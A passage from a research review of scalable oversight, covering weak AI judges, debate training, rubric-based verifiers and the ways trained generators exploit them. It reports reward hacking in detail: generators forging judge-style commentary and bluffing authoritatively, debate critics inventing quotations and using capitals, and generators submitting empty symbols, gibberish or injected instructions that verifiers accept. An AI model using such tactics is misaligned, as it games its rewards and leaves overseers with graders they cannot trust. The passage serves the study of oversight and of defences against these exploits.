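Judges with a higher AUC tended to have lower plateaus. Rank correlation compares only the order of the pairings and runs from −1 to 1. It was −0.69 between plateau and AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 between plateau and gap (−0.80 to 0.34). The second interval is compatible with no relationship. For onset, the correlation was 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals include zero.

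These figures favour the critic account but are not conclusive. The difference between the two plateau correlations is −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the 12 pairings as independent when many share a judge and each uses one of only two generators.

The way the gap is measured makes the two accounts hard to separate. For any one generator, the gap is the logit of the AUC minus a constant, so both measures rank the judges in the same order. Only comparisons between generators can distinguish the accounts, and Wang used only two generators. The AUC, like any measure of a critic's accuracy, also depends partly on the generator.

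### Changing only the generator

Four of the judges trained both generators, which allows a simpler test. Before training, all four accepted a larger share of the larger generator's errors than of the smaller one's. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of the smaller generator's errors and 22% of the larger one's. The rates were 27% and 36% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and the other two judges showed gaps of 9 to 11 points. *Variation in Verification* found the same pattern with much larger models.

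Training did not widen this advantage. The larger generator reached a clearly lower plateau than the smaller one under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge (0.65 compared with 0.82) and about the same plateau under the other three. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, its corrected plateau is 0.37, level with the smaller generator's. The table shows 0.41 because the program that read the larger generator's final answers marked some right answers as wrong.

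The evidence on speed is mixed. Under Wang's preregistered decision rule, the larger generator fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge about twice as fast as the smaller one, as the gap account predicts. He rejected this conclusion because the effect disappeared at the lower threshold and when he measured progress by KL divergence. His reasons are sound, but he set aside the preregistered result after seeing the data. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger generator was slower than the smaller one.

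### Judges of equal size

The three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters all trained the smaller generator, yet their plateaus ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. Late in training, the Qwen judge (AUC 0.885) accepted 47% of wrong answers, the Llama judge (0.842) 76% and the OLMo-2 judge (0.829) 89%. Judges with higher AUCs were exploited less, but small differences in AUC went with large differences in exploitation.

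Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau. The largest improvement was 0.44, between the Qwen judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters. OLMo-2 improved by only 0.14 between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and its larger judge did worse than the Qwen judge with 3 billion. In the Llama and OLMo-2 families, the smaller and larger judges also come from different releases, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

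The judge that best resisted exploitation was a Qwen model, like the generators, even though judges tend to accept errors from their own family more readily. Sharing a family with the generator is evidently not enough to make a judge easy to exploit, at least on simple mathematics.

Wang also tested whether measurements made before training could predict the plateau. He screened eight candidate measures on the first eight pairings, chose the most promising, and fixed its predictions before training against three new judges. The chosen measure ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while plain AUC ranked all three correctly and had about half the average error (0.095 compared with 0.188). A random guess would order three judges correctly one time in six, so this result only slightly supports AUC.

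### What the generators learned

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell. Wang's generators showed almost no early gain. No pairing of generator and judge ever raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points, even though the judges accepted more and more answers. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller generator, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge, accuracy fell to 2%.

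To check whether the generators could learn from this training method, Wang repeated it with the answer key as the reward. The larger generator's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose by 5.4 percentage points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its earlier failure to improve was due to the judges. The smaller generator gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so it might not have learned much from a perfect judge either. This control had only two runs per generator.

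The answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The generator correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer. Among 220 answers that fooled a judge, the first mistake was most often a wrong plan (127 answers), followed by an arithmetic slip (54) and a misread quantity (28). Arithmetic slips were no more common among answers that fooled the weaker Qwen judges than among those that fooled the stronger one.

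The generators were weak solvers whose mistakes a schoolchild could find, yet they still fooled much larger judges. This does not fit the intuition behind the gap account, which is that an able generator makes errors too subtle for its critic to catch.

Wang also gave Llama-3.2-3B, a judge that had played no part in the training, wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly raised Llama's false-positive rate, but those that had fooled the two stronger ones raised it somewhat, with fooled fractions of 0.07 to 0.36. Fooling a stronger judge may require errors that are more convincing in general.

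### When accuracy is a poor guide

Lyu and colleagues found a case in which the more accurate judge was easier to exploit. They compared a judge with a version of it that had extra training as a verifier. The version with extra training was more accurate on the generator's ordinary answers (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but it accepted certain empty answers far more often. On hard problems, generators trained from the same starting points exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

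Among Lyu and colleagues' four main judges, generators exploited the more accurate ones slightly more often. This may differ from Wang's result because the generators exploited a different kind of error. Wang's judges had no answer key, and his generators exploited them with ordinary wrong solutions. AUC measures how well a judge tells such solutions from correct ones. Lyu and colleagues' judges compared each answer with a reference and made few mistakes on ordinary answers, but the generators exploited them with empty answers that rarely appear in a normal test set.

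An explanation based on the critic's own ability therefore has to define ability more broadly than average accuracy. It also has to include the generator, because the generator's habits help determine which of the critic's flaws it learns to exploit during training.

### Why the gap account survives

Wang's experiment barely tests the case that worries proponents of the gap account, in which the generator is clearly more capable than its critic. Only one of his judges, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its generator, and it solved almost as many of the held-out problems as the generator did.

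This pairing is also hard to interpret on its own. The natural comparison is the same generator with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Onset came after 18 steps with the smaller judge and 17 with the larger, and the plateaus were 0.98 and 0.97, so the smaller judge had almost no room to do worse. The judges also came from different model families. Wang had stated before the runs that this pairing could not show which account was right.

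He had first planned to use a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, but its AUC was 0.58, below his minimum of 0.60. A judge so close to guessing would have revealed little, because it accepts many wrong answers before training begins. Testing the gap explanation properly requires a judge that is competent but much less capable than its generator, which probably means using larger models than these.

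The judges also gave their verdicts without reasoning, and the gap in solving ability might matter more with judges that reason. The study covers a single task with easy problems, and the gap might matter only above some level of generator ability that neither model reached. Because the generators hardly improved under the judges' rewards, the study also provides little evidence about a generator that overtakes its critic during training.

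Other experiments are compatible with the gap account. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening a frozen judge made exploitation faster, though the critic account predicts that too. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides stronger evidence from generators of four sizes trained to write stories against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Quality under the gold standard peaked around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter generator, around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one, and near the end of the run for the two smaller ones.

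## A judge weaker than its policy, with and without an opposing critic

In the experiment that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues published in August 2026, the generator clearly overtook its judge, which none of Wang's generators did. It began slightly below the judge's level on the task but soon passed it. In some runs the judge read only the generator's solutions, and in others it also read a second model's arguments against them.

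### A generator that overtakes its judge

The generator was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The task was competition mathematics at about the level of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with half the problems held out for validation. Every problem had a known answer, but the team used the answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that trained on them.

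To confirm that the judge was the weaker model, the team had it solve the problems itself, and it solved 65.6% of the training problems and 66.7% of the held-out ones. The generator reached 72.6% on the held-out problems when trained on the judge's verdicts and 77.3% when trained on the answer key. The capability gap, measured by solve rate, was therefore modest, at about 6 to 11 points at the generator's best.

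The judge read each solution eight times and voted on whether the final answer was right. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour. To track the judge's reliability, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. The hypothetical judge from earlier, which accepted 54 of 60 right answers and 8 of 40 wrong ones, has an MCC of 0.71. If it starts accepting 32 of the 40 wrong answers, its MCC drops to 0.14. The MCC also drops if a judge starts rejecting right answers, which becomes important once another model argues against the generator.

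Without an opposing critic, the reward kept rising, but accuracy on held-out problems rose and then declined. The judge's MCC fell steadily. Gao and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall in accuracy with reward models.

The generator learned to influence the judge directly. Its solutions began to include commentary written as if by the judge or an opponent. They took on an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so the solutions must have caused this.

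Wang's much smaller generators relied on ordinary wrong solutions instead, perhaps because they rarely produced anything like a forged verdict for training to reinforce.

The tricks also carried over between problems more easily than mathematical skill did. With only 20% of the training data, the model trained on the answer key did much better on its training problems than on new ones. This gap grew far less for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. The team attributes this to the fact that one trick can work on the judge whatever the question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few exploitable tasks in a large training set could teach the generator a trick that it then uses everywhere.

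Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the generator exploited it even faster. When the generator had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without them.

### How debate training works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise stronger models. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues turned the idea into a training procedure in which one model plays both sides:

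1. As the generator, the model reasons in private and then writes a visible solution.
2. As the opposing critic, the same model reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The generator's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the opposing critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the opposing critic 0.25.
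5. The training algorithm updates the shared weights using both roles, with about half of each batch devoted to each.

Each side gains only what the other loses, so the opposing critic gets a higher reward if it can show the judge what is wrong with a convincing solution.

Developers would keep only the generator's first response at deployment and discard the critique. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore do not object in principle to the opposing critic lying. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and care only whether the first response ends up correct and aligned.

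They also see debate more as a way to train models than as a guard against models that are already misaligned. Even in theory, its verdicts are reliable only if both sides try to win. Two misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, so debate has to start with models that do not already collude.

### Accuracy with an opposing critic

With an opposing critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy levelled off after its peak instead of falling. The table gives peak accuracy on held-out problems.

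| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with an opposing critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This percentage is uncertain because it rests on three runs without an opposing critic, four with one, and a single run with the answer key. If the answer-key run had peaked at the lower end of its interval, the share would be about 66%. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warned that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

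The stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key could not find the peak and would not know when to stop training. With the judge alone, they could easily train past the peak while the reward was still rising.

The runs with and without an opposing critic also differed in other ways. To keep debate training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Slower learning could account for part of the delay in exploitation. However, when the team matched earlier and later versions of the two players against each other, the generator seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and its accuracy did not collapse afterwards. The team does not know why debate keeps the judge reliable, or why accuracy plateaus below the level reached with the answer key.

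The incentives also had more effect than the prompts. In most runs, the opposing critic was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was right. In another test, the generator was instructed to give wrong final answers. Accuracy still recovered during training, with or without an opposing critic, to a peak similar to that of the ordinary runs. This was a mild test, because a model that follows a bad instruction is easier to correct than one that has learned a bad goal.

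### Weakening the judge further

The team then weakened the judge without changing its weights. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it had little chance of solving a problem itself. Without an opposing critic, the generator exploited this judge faster than the normal one. With an opposing critic, the weakened judge took longer to exploit, but it was still much less robust than the normal judge.

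Adding a rebuttal partly made up for the judge's weakness. The generator responded to the critique, and the judge read all three texts before voting. The weakened judge was most reliable with the rebuttal and least reliable with no debate, and the generator's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, accuracy came close to the normal judge's level with a single critique. The rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

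With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's with one critique, but declined at about the same rate. The team suggests that the rate of decline may matter more for accuracy than the starting level, though a low level slows learning.

The faster exploitation fits both the gap account and the critic account, but neither fully explains the effect of the rebuttal. The judge and the generator's starting weights were the same in each case, yet the judge was harder to exploit when it also read the rebuttal. The judge's solving ability and its accuracy when working alone therefore do not fully determine how easily a generator can exploit it.

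### The opposing critic exploits the judge too

The accuracy figures were more encouraging than the debates themselves. In front of the normal judge, the opposing critic sometimes pointed out steps the generator had skipped and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem. In front of the weakened judge, it mostly bluffed by inventing quotations, claiming that the generator had misread the question, and putting its accusations in bold type and capital letters. When the generator could reply, it used the same tactics.

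In preliminary experiments without a length limit, the opposing critic wrote longer and longer critiques, exploited the judge's bias towards long text and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. To prevent this, the team capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the reward for longer ones. All three limits gave similar results, though at 150 words the opposing critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

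The opposing critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes and needs only one objection that works, while the generator has to prepare for any objection. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that debate training with current models will probably lead to exploitation of the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. Their positive result therefore depends on a word limit that they arrived at by trial. With only 150 words, an opposing critic may be unable to explain subtle errors, which are the ones a weak judge most needs help with.

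A further experiment suggests that telling the truth is not the easiest way for a critic to win. The team froze the generator and rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not the solution was right, but the critic improved only slowly. When its task was to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. The critic could therefore identify wrong solutions but had trouble persuading the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change.

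Kenton, Janzer and colleagues discuss a concurrent project on debate training that had more mixed results. It trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on an easier set of competition problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The generator became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable. The opposing critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In the longer version of the game, the opposing critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

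Accuracy could still rise if the judge rejects right solutions even slightly less often than wrong solutions to the same problem, because the right ones then earn above-average reward. Exploitation by the generator does more harm because it rewards wrong solutions directly.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to the tasks. Qwen could already solve and judge most of the easier problems, so the other project limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Critique length may also have mattered, since that project's critiques could run to several hundred words, well above the DeepMind limits.

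### Whether the opposing critic needs training

The DeepMind team concluded that the generator and the opposing critic have to train together, because in preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone and sometimes did worse. Training both roles is slower and harder to keep stable than training one.

Arcadia Alignment reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2026 with an experiment that replaced training with best-of-n selection. For each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual logic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. An open judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every combination. The researchers could then strengthen the generator by selecting solutions that scored well, and the opposing critic by selecting critiques that lowered the score.

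Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on the programming problems and raised it by about 20 points on the logic puzzles. Adding a single ordinary critique counteracted the harm on programming and formal proofs. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead brought almost no further improvement. A rebuttal helped on programming and logic but hurt on formal proofs.

The disagreement may be because best-of-n selection treats each problem separately, so the generator never learns a trick that works on a fixed critic across many problems. An untrained critic may be enough when developers use the judge as a filter but too weak when they use it as a training reward. Arcadia Alignment cautions that its sample was small, that its data could not reveal small benefits from a stronger critic, and that such benefits might appear under greater optimization pressure.

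Debate training has also failed outright. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested a different design, in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator assigns a probability to each. In reading-comprehension tasks, the two sides settled into uninformative routines or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Both roles used a model with 1 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

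### Debate without training

Most of the evidence on debate comes from models that argue without any training for it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides of questions from nine tasks before judges of varying strength. On every kind of task, judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. But the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat.

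Debate is less likely to beat a judge that answers the question on its own. In the 2024 study, debate clearly beat such a judge only when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro gained little or nothing from debate, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without it. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference. These results describe only how judges respond to untrained debaters, as the study left training for later work.

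Results with newer models are still mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about unfamiliar technologies. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Most of the other AI judges showed no comparable gain. The people had far more room to improve, so the comparison does not show that they judge arguments better in general.

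Part of the problem may be that debate forces one side to defend a wrong answer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two stronger models revise their answers while looking for the source of their disagreement. Weaker judges then picked the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. The method assumes that both models are trying to find the truth, so it offers little protection if training has taught one of them to deceive the judge.

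### When a critique helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that separate debate's successes from its failures. In their version of debate, a generator solves a problem, and a second copy of the same model is free to agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker judge then sees the same problem and decides whether the solution is right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics.

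They score the judge by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Each F1 score combines the share of those answers the judge identifies with the share of its verdicts of that kind that are correct. Macro-F1 penalizes a judge that accepts every solution. If 60.8% of solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

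The table gives the judge's macro-F1 when it reads the solution alone, the solution with the generator's further defence of it, the solution with one critique, or a full debate with rebuttals.

| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Solution alone | With defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
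| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
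| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved on the generator's one-sided defence in five of the eight cases. But a judge that supplies a training reward usually reads only the solution, and debate improved on that baseline in only four. In the fifth case, gpt-oss on mathematics, the defence misled the judge and the critic only reversed that effect.

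Where debate helped on code and logic, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions. This false-positive rate was 7.3 to 10.0 points lower than with the one-sided defence, while the rate at which judges rejected correct solutions hardly changed. The size of the gains depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, debate's advantage for the larger Qwen pair on code shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3.

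A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. In the code and logic pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that a rebuttal did help their weakened judge, but their opposing critic was trained to win and often bluffed, so the generator had more to rebut.

The size of the capability gap does not predict which pairs benefit from debate. On code, Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the problems and its judge solved 65.2%, a gap of 8.5 points. The gpt-oss pair had a similar gap of 8.7 points, with 67.7% for the policy and 59.0% for the judge. Debate helped the Qwen judge a great deal but did not help the gpt-oss judge. It also greatly helped the judge with the widest gap, on the logic puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge 12.5%, a gap of 50 points.

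According to Elasky and colleagues, two conditions must hold for a judge to benefit from a critic. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, which was not the case in the two code pairings that did not benefit. The judge must also check the critic's argument instead of merely summarizing it. In samples of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Judges in the successful pairings checked at least 78% of the time in every format.

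In their update, the researchers describe the second condition as a capability threshold. Below it, judges summarize arguments instead of checking them, and when they do check, they make elementary arithmetic mistakes. The solve rate needed to benefit varies by task. On code, only the judge that solved 65% of the problems benefited, while those that solved 59% and 52% did not. On the much harder logic puzzles, a judge that solved 12.5% benefited. The data cannot show which condition matters more, because the original study had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two.

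Even judges above the threshold rely heavily on the critic. On one set of problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The problems that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too, so this gap overstates the critic's influence. Still, the researchers describe much of the judge's behaviour as rubber-stamping, even though they prompted it to check both sides. This does little harm while the critic is honest and usually right, but training that rewards the critic for winning could make it dishonest and often wrong.

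A reader of the update objected that a critic that is free to agree is part of a grading procedure rather than an opponent, and that macro-F1 might favour debate by rewarding balanced verdicts. The researchers agreed that their setup was not adversarial. When they recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, the five gains over the one-sided defence remained, ranging from 5.8 to 14.3 points.

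### Criticism without a verdict

A weak model can also criticize a stronger model's answer without deciding whether it is right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The comment only needs to point in a useful direction, for example by noting that a condition is missing. The strong model isn't rewarded for the critic's approval, so it has no incentive to fool the critic.

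On 60 AIME problems, Qwen3-1.7B alone solved 40.0% and Qwen3-8B alone solved 71.7%. With comments from the smaller model, the larger one solved 75.0%, or two more problems. On a test of following detailed instructions, comments from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 61.6% to 72.1%. Much of that gain may come from the second attempt itself, since the larger model still scored 68.3% when the researchers deliberately reused comments that had turned right answers into wrong ones, where they could find any. On hard science questions, with 16 attempts allowed, such comments eliminated the benefit.

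Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would after reading a useful comment. Its average score on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%, and on science questions from 38.2% to a best of 42.7%, before falling to 39.3% by the end of training. Before training, however, they used a correctness check to discard every comment from the weak critic that did not lead to a correct revised answer. No such check exists for open-ended work.

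## Stronger verifiers and verifiers updated during training

Debate gives the judge more to read without changing the judge. Developers can also replace the judge with a better one or keep updating it as the generator learns. Papers on these two approaches usually call the judge a verifier.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, a team at the data company Scale AI compared a weak and a strong verifier on medical and science questions. Such questions often have no single right answer, so each came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. The verifier marks each criterion as met (g = 1) or not met (g = 0), and the reward is the share of the total weight w that it marks as met:

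reward = Σ w·g / Σ w

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the verifier accepts the first and the last, the reward is 0.7.

The generator was Qwen2.5-7B, the weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong verifier was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that costs much more to run. A reference panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers for evaluation only. The team first tested many candidate verifiers on the untrained generator's answers and found that size was a poor guide to quality. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on about 90% of criteria in both medicine and science, while the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62% in medicine and 68% in science, mostly because it accepted too much.

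### Gains that did not transfer

Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria the verifier had newly accepted and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Verifier | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
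| Science | Weak | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak verifier, the training reward ended at or near its peak, but real improvement had stopped long before. The panel's average score for medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36. In science, it rose only from 0.30 to 0.35. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the generator trained on the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 but had lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The generator trained on the strong verifier reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

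The larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, got higher scores from the panel, but their share of rejected credits rose by about as much.

The panel is an imperfect standard. Its members had a macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.81 against the verdicts of medical and science experts, and the strong verifier had 0.80 in both subjects. Some of the credits that the panel rejected under the strong verifier may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between equally good judges, which would also explain why their share did not grow. The weak verifier scored 0.76 and 0.75, only about five points lower, but was exploited much more. Each configuration had only one training run.

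GPT-5.4 then described why the verifier had wrongly credited each of 53,447 criteria, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the verifier had accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement, such as naming two symptoms when the criterion required three. In 35%, it had given credit for something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, it had accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The team concludes that the failures come from the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than from the weaknesses of a particular model. Both verifiers came from OpenAI, however, so they may share weaknesses.

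### When the rubric is incomplete

A stronger verifier applies the rubric more accurately, but it can't penalize a fault the rubric leaves out. To separate the two problems, the team compared the verifier's verdicts with the panel's on the same rubric to find the verifier's errors, and compared the panel's verdicts with and without the rubric to find what the rubric misses.

With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the answers of the medical generator trained on the strong verifier to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

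The rubrics help to explain this result. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Answers that met more of the "contain something" criteria made more claims and more false claims, although the share of claims that were false did not rise. These are correlations, and the team did not test whether a more balanced rubric would prevent the decline.

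The comparison without a rubric was not entirely neutral either. Its instructions told the judges to count false claims and to mark down answers that list many items and get several wrong. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer the rubric had encouraged. By contrast, the trained model scored higher than the original on HealthBench's physician-written criteria.

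A stronger verifier still reduced the damage. In medicine, judges without a rubric found that overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong verifier and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively. Later work tries to improve the rubrics or how training uses them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step so that the rubric keeps changing during training.

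### A warning sign inside the generator

Running three leading models as a panel throughout training is expensive. The Scale AI team therefore also proposed a measure that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap, which compares how the generator writes with and without the rubric in front of it:

1. The generator sees a question and its rubric, and writes ten answers.
2. The researchers calculate the average log-probability per token that the generator assigns to those answers when it sees the rubric.
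3. They repeat the calculation with only the question in view, subtract the first average from the second, and average the result over 300 questions.

If the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap of zero would mean the generator answers as though it had the rubric even when it doesn't. This is a useful target because generators do well when they can see the rubric. The panel gave the original model 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science when it had the rubric, which is higher than training ever achieved without it.

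The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak verifiers, the gap stopped shrinking in the middle of training, at about the time real improvement stopped. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, developers who stopped training at the smallest gap would have ended at most 0.13 percentage points below the best panel score. Following the training reward instead would have left them 0.45 to 1.81 points below it, so the practical benefit was small. The measure also cannot detect an incomplete rubric. Under the strong verifiers, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, although judges without the rubric thought the answers had become worse.

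### Verifiers that become more accurate and less safe

A verifier with an answer key has an easier job, since it only has to decide whether two answers match. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that generators can exploit such verifiers too. They started with a hand-written program that compares answers. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of right ones on average because of differences in format, and they rejected more when a stronger generator wrote the answers. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck every answer the program rejected.

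With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model in this role, a 7-billion-parameter generator reached an average of 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the program alone. Huang and colleagues then trained the small model to verify answers. On a fixed test set, it accepted 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But the generator did worse when rewarded by the trained verifier, with a best average of 55.6%. After about 450 training steps, the reward jumped while accuracy, as measured by GPT-4o with the answer key, fell steeply. The generator had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish.

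The team also tested many verifiers on 13 kinds of trick answer. The table shows how often, in per cent, some of these verifiers accepted four of the tricks.

| Verifier | Reassuring opening | Empty symbol | Gibberish | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, off the shelf | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.8 | 5.3 |
| The same model after verifier training | 35.0 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 16.1 |
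| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 4.5 | 18.9 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
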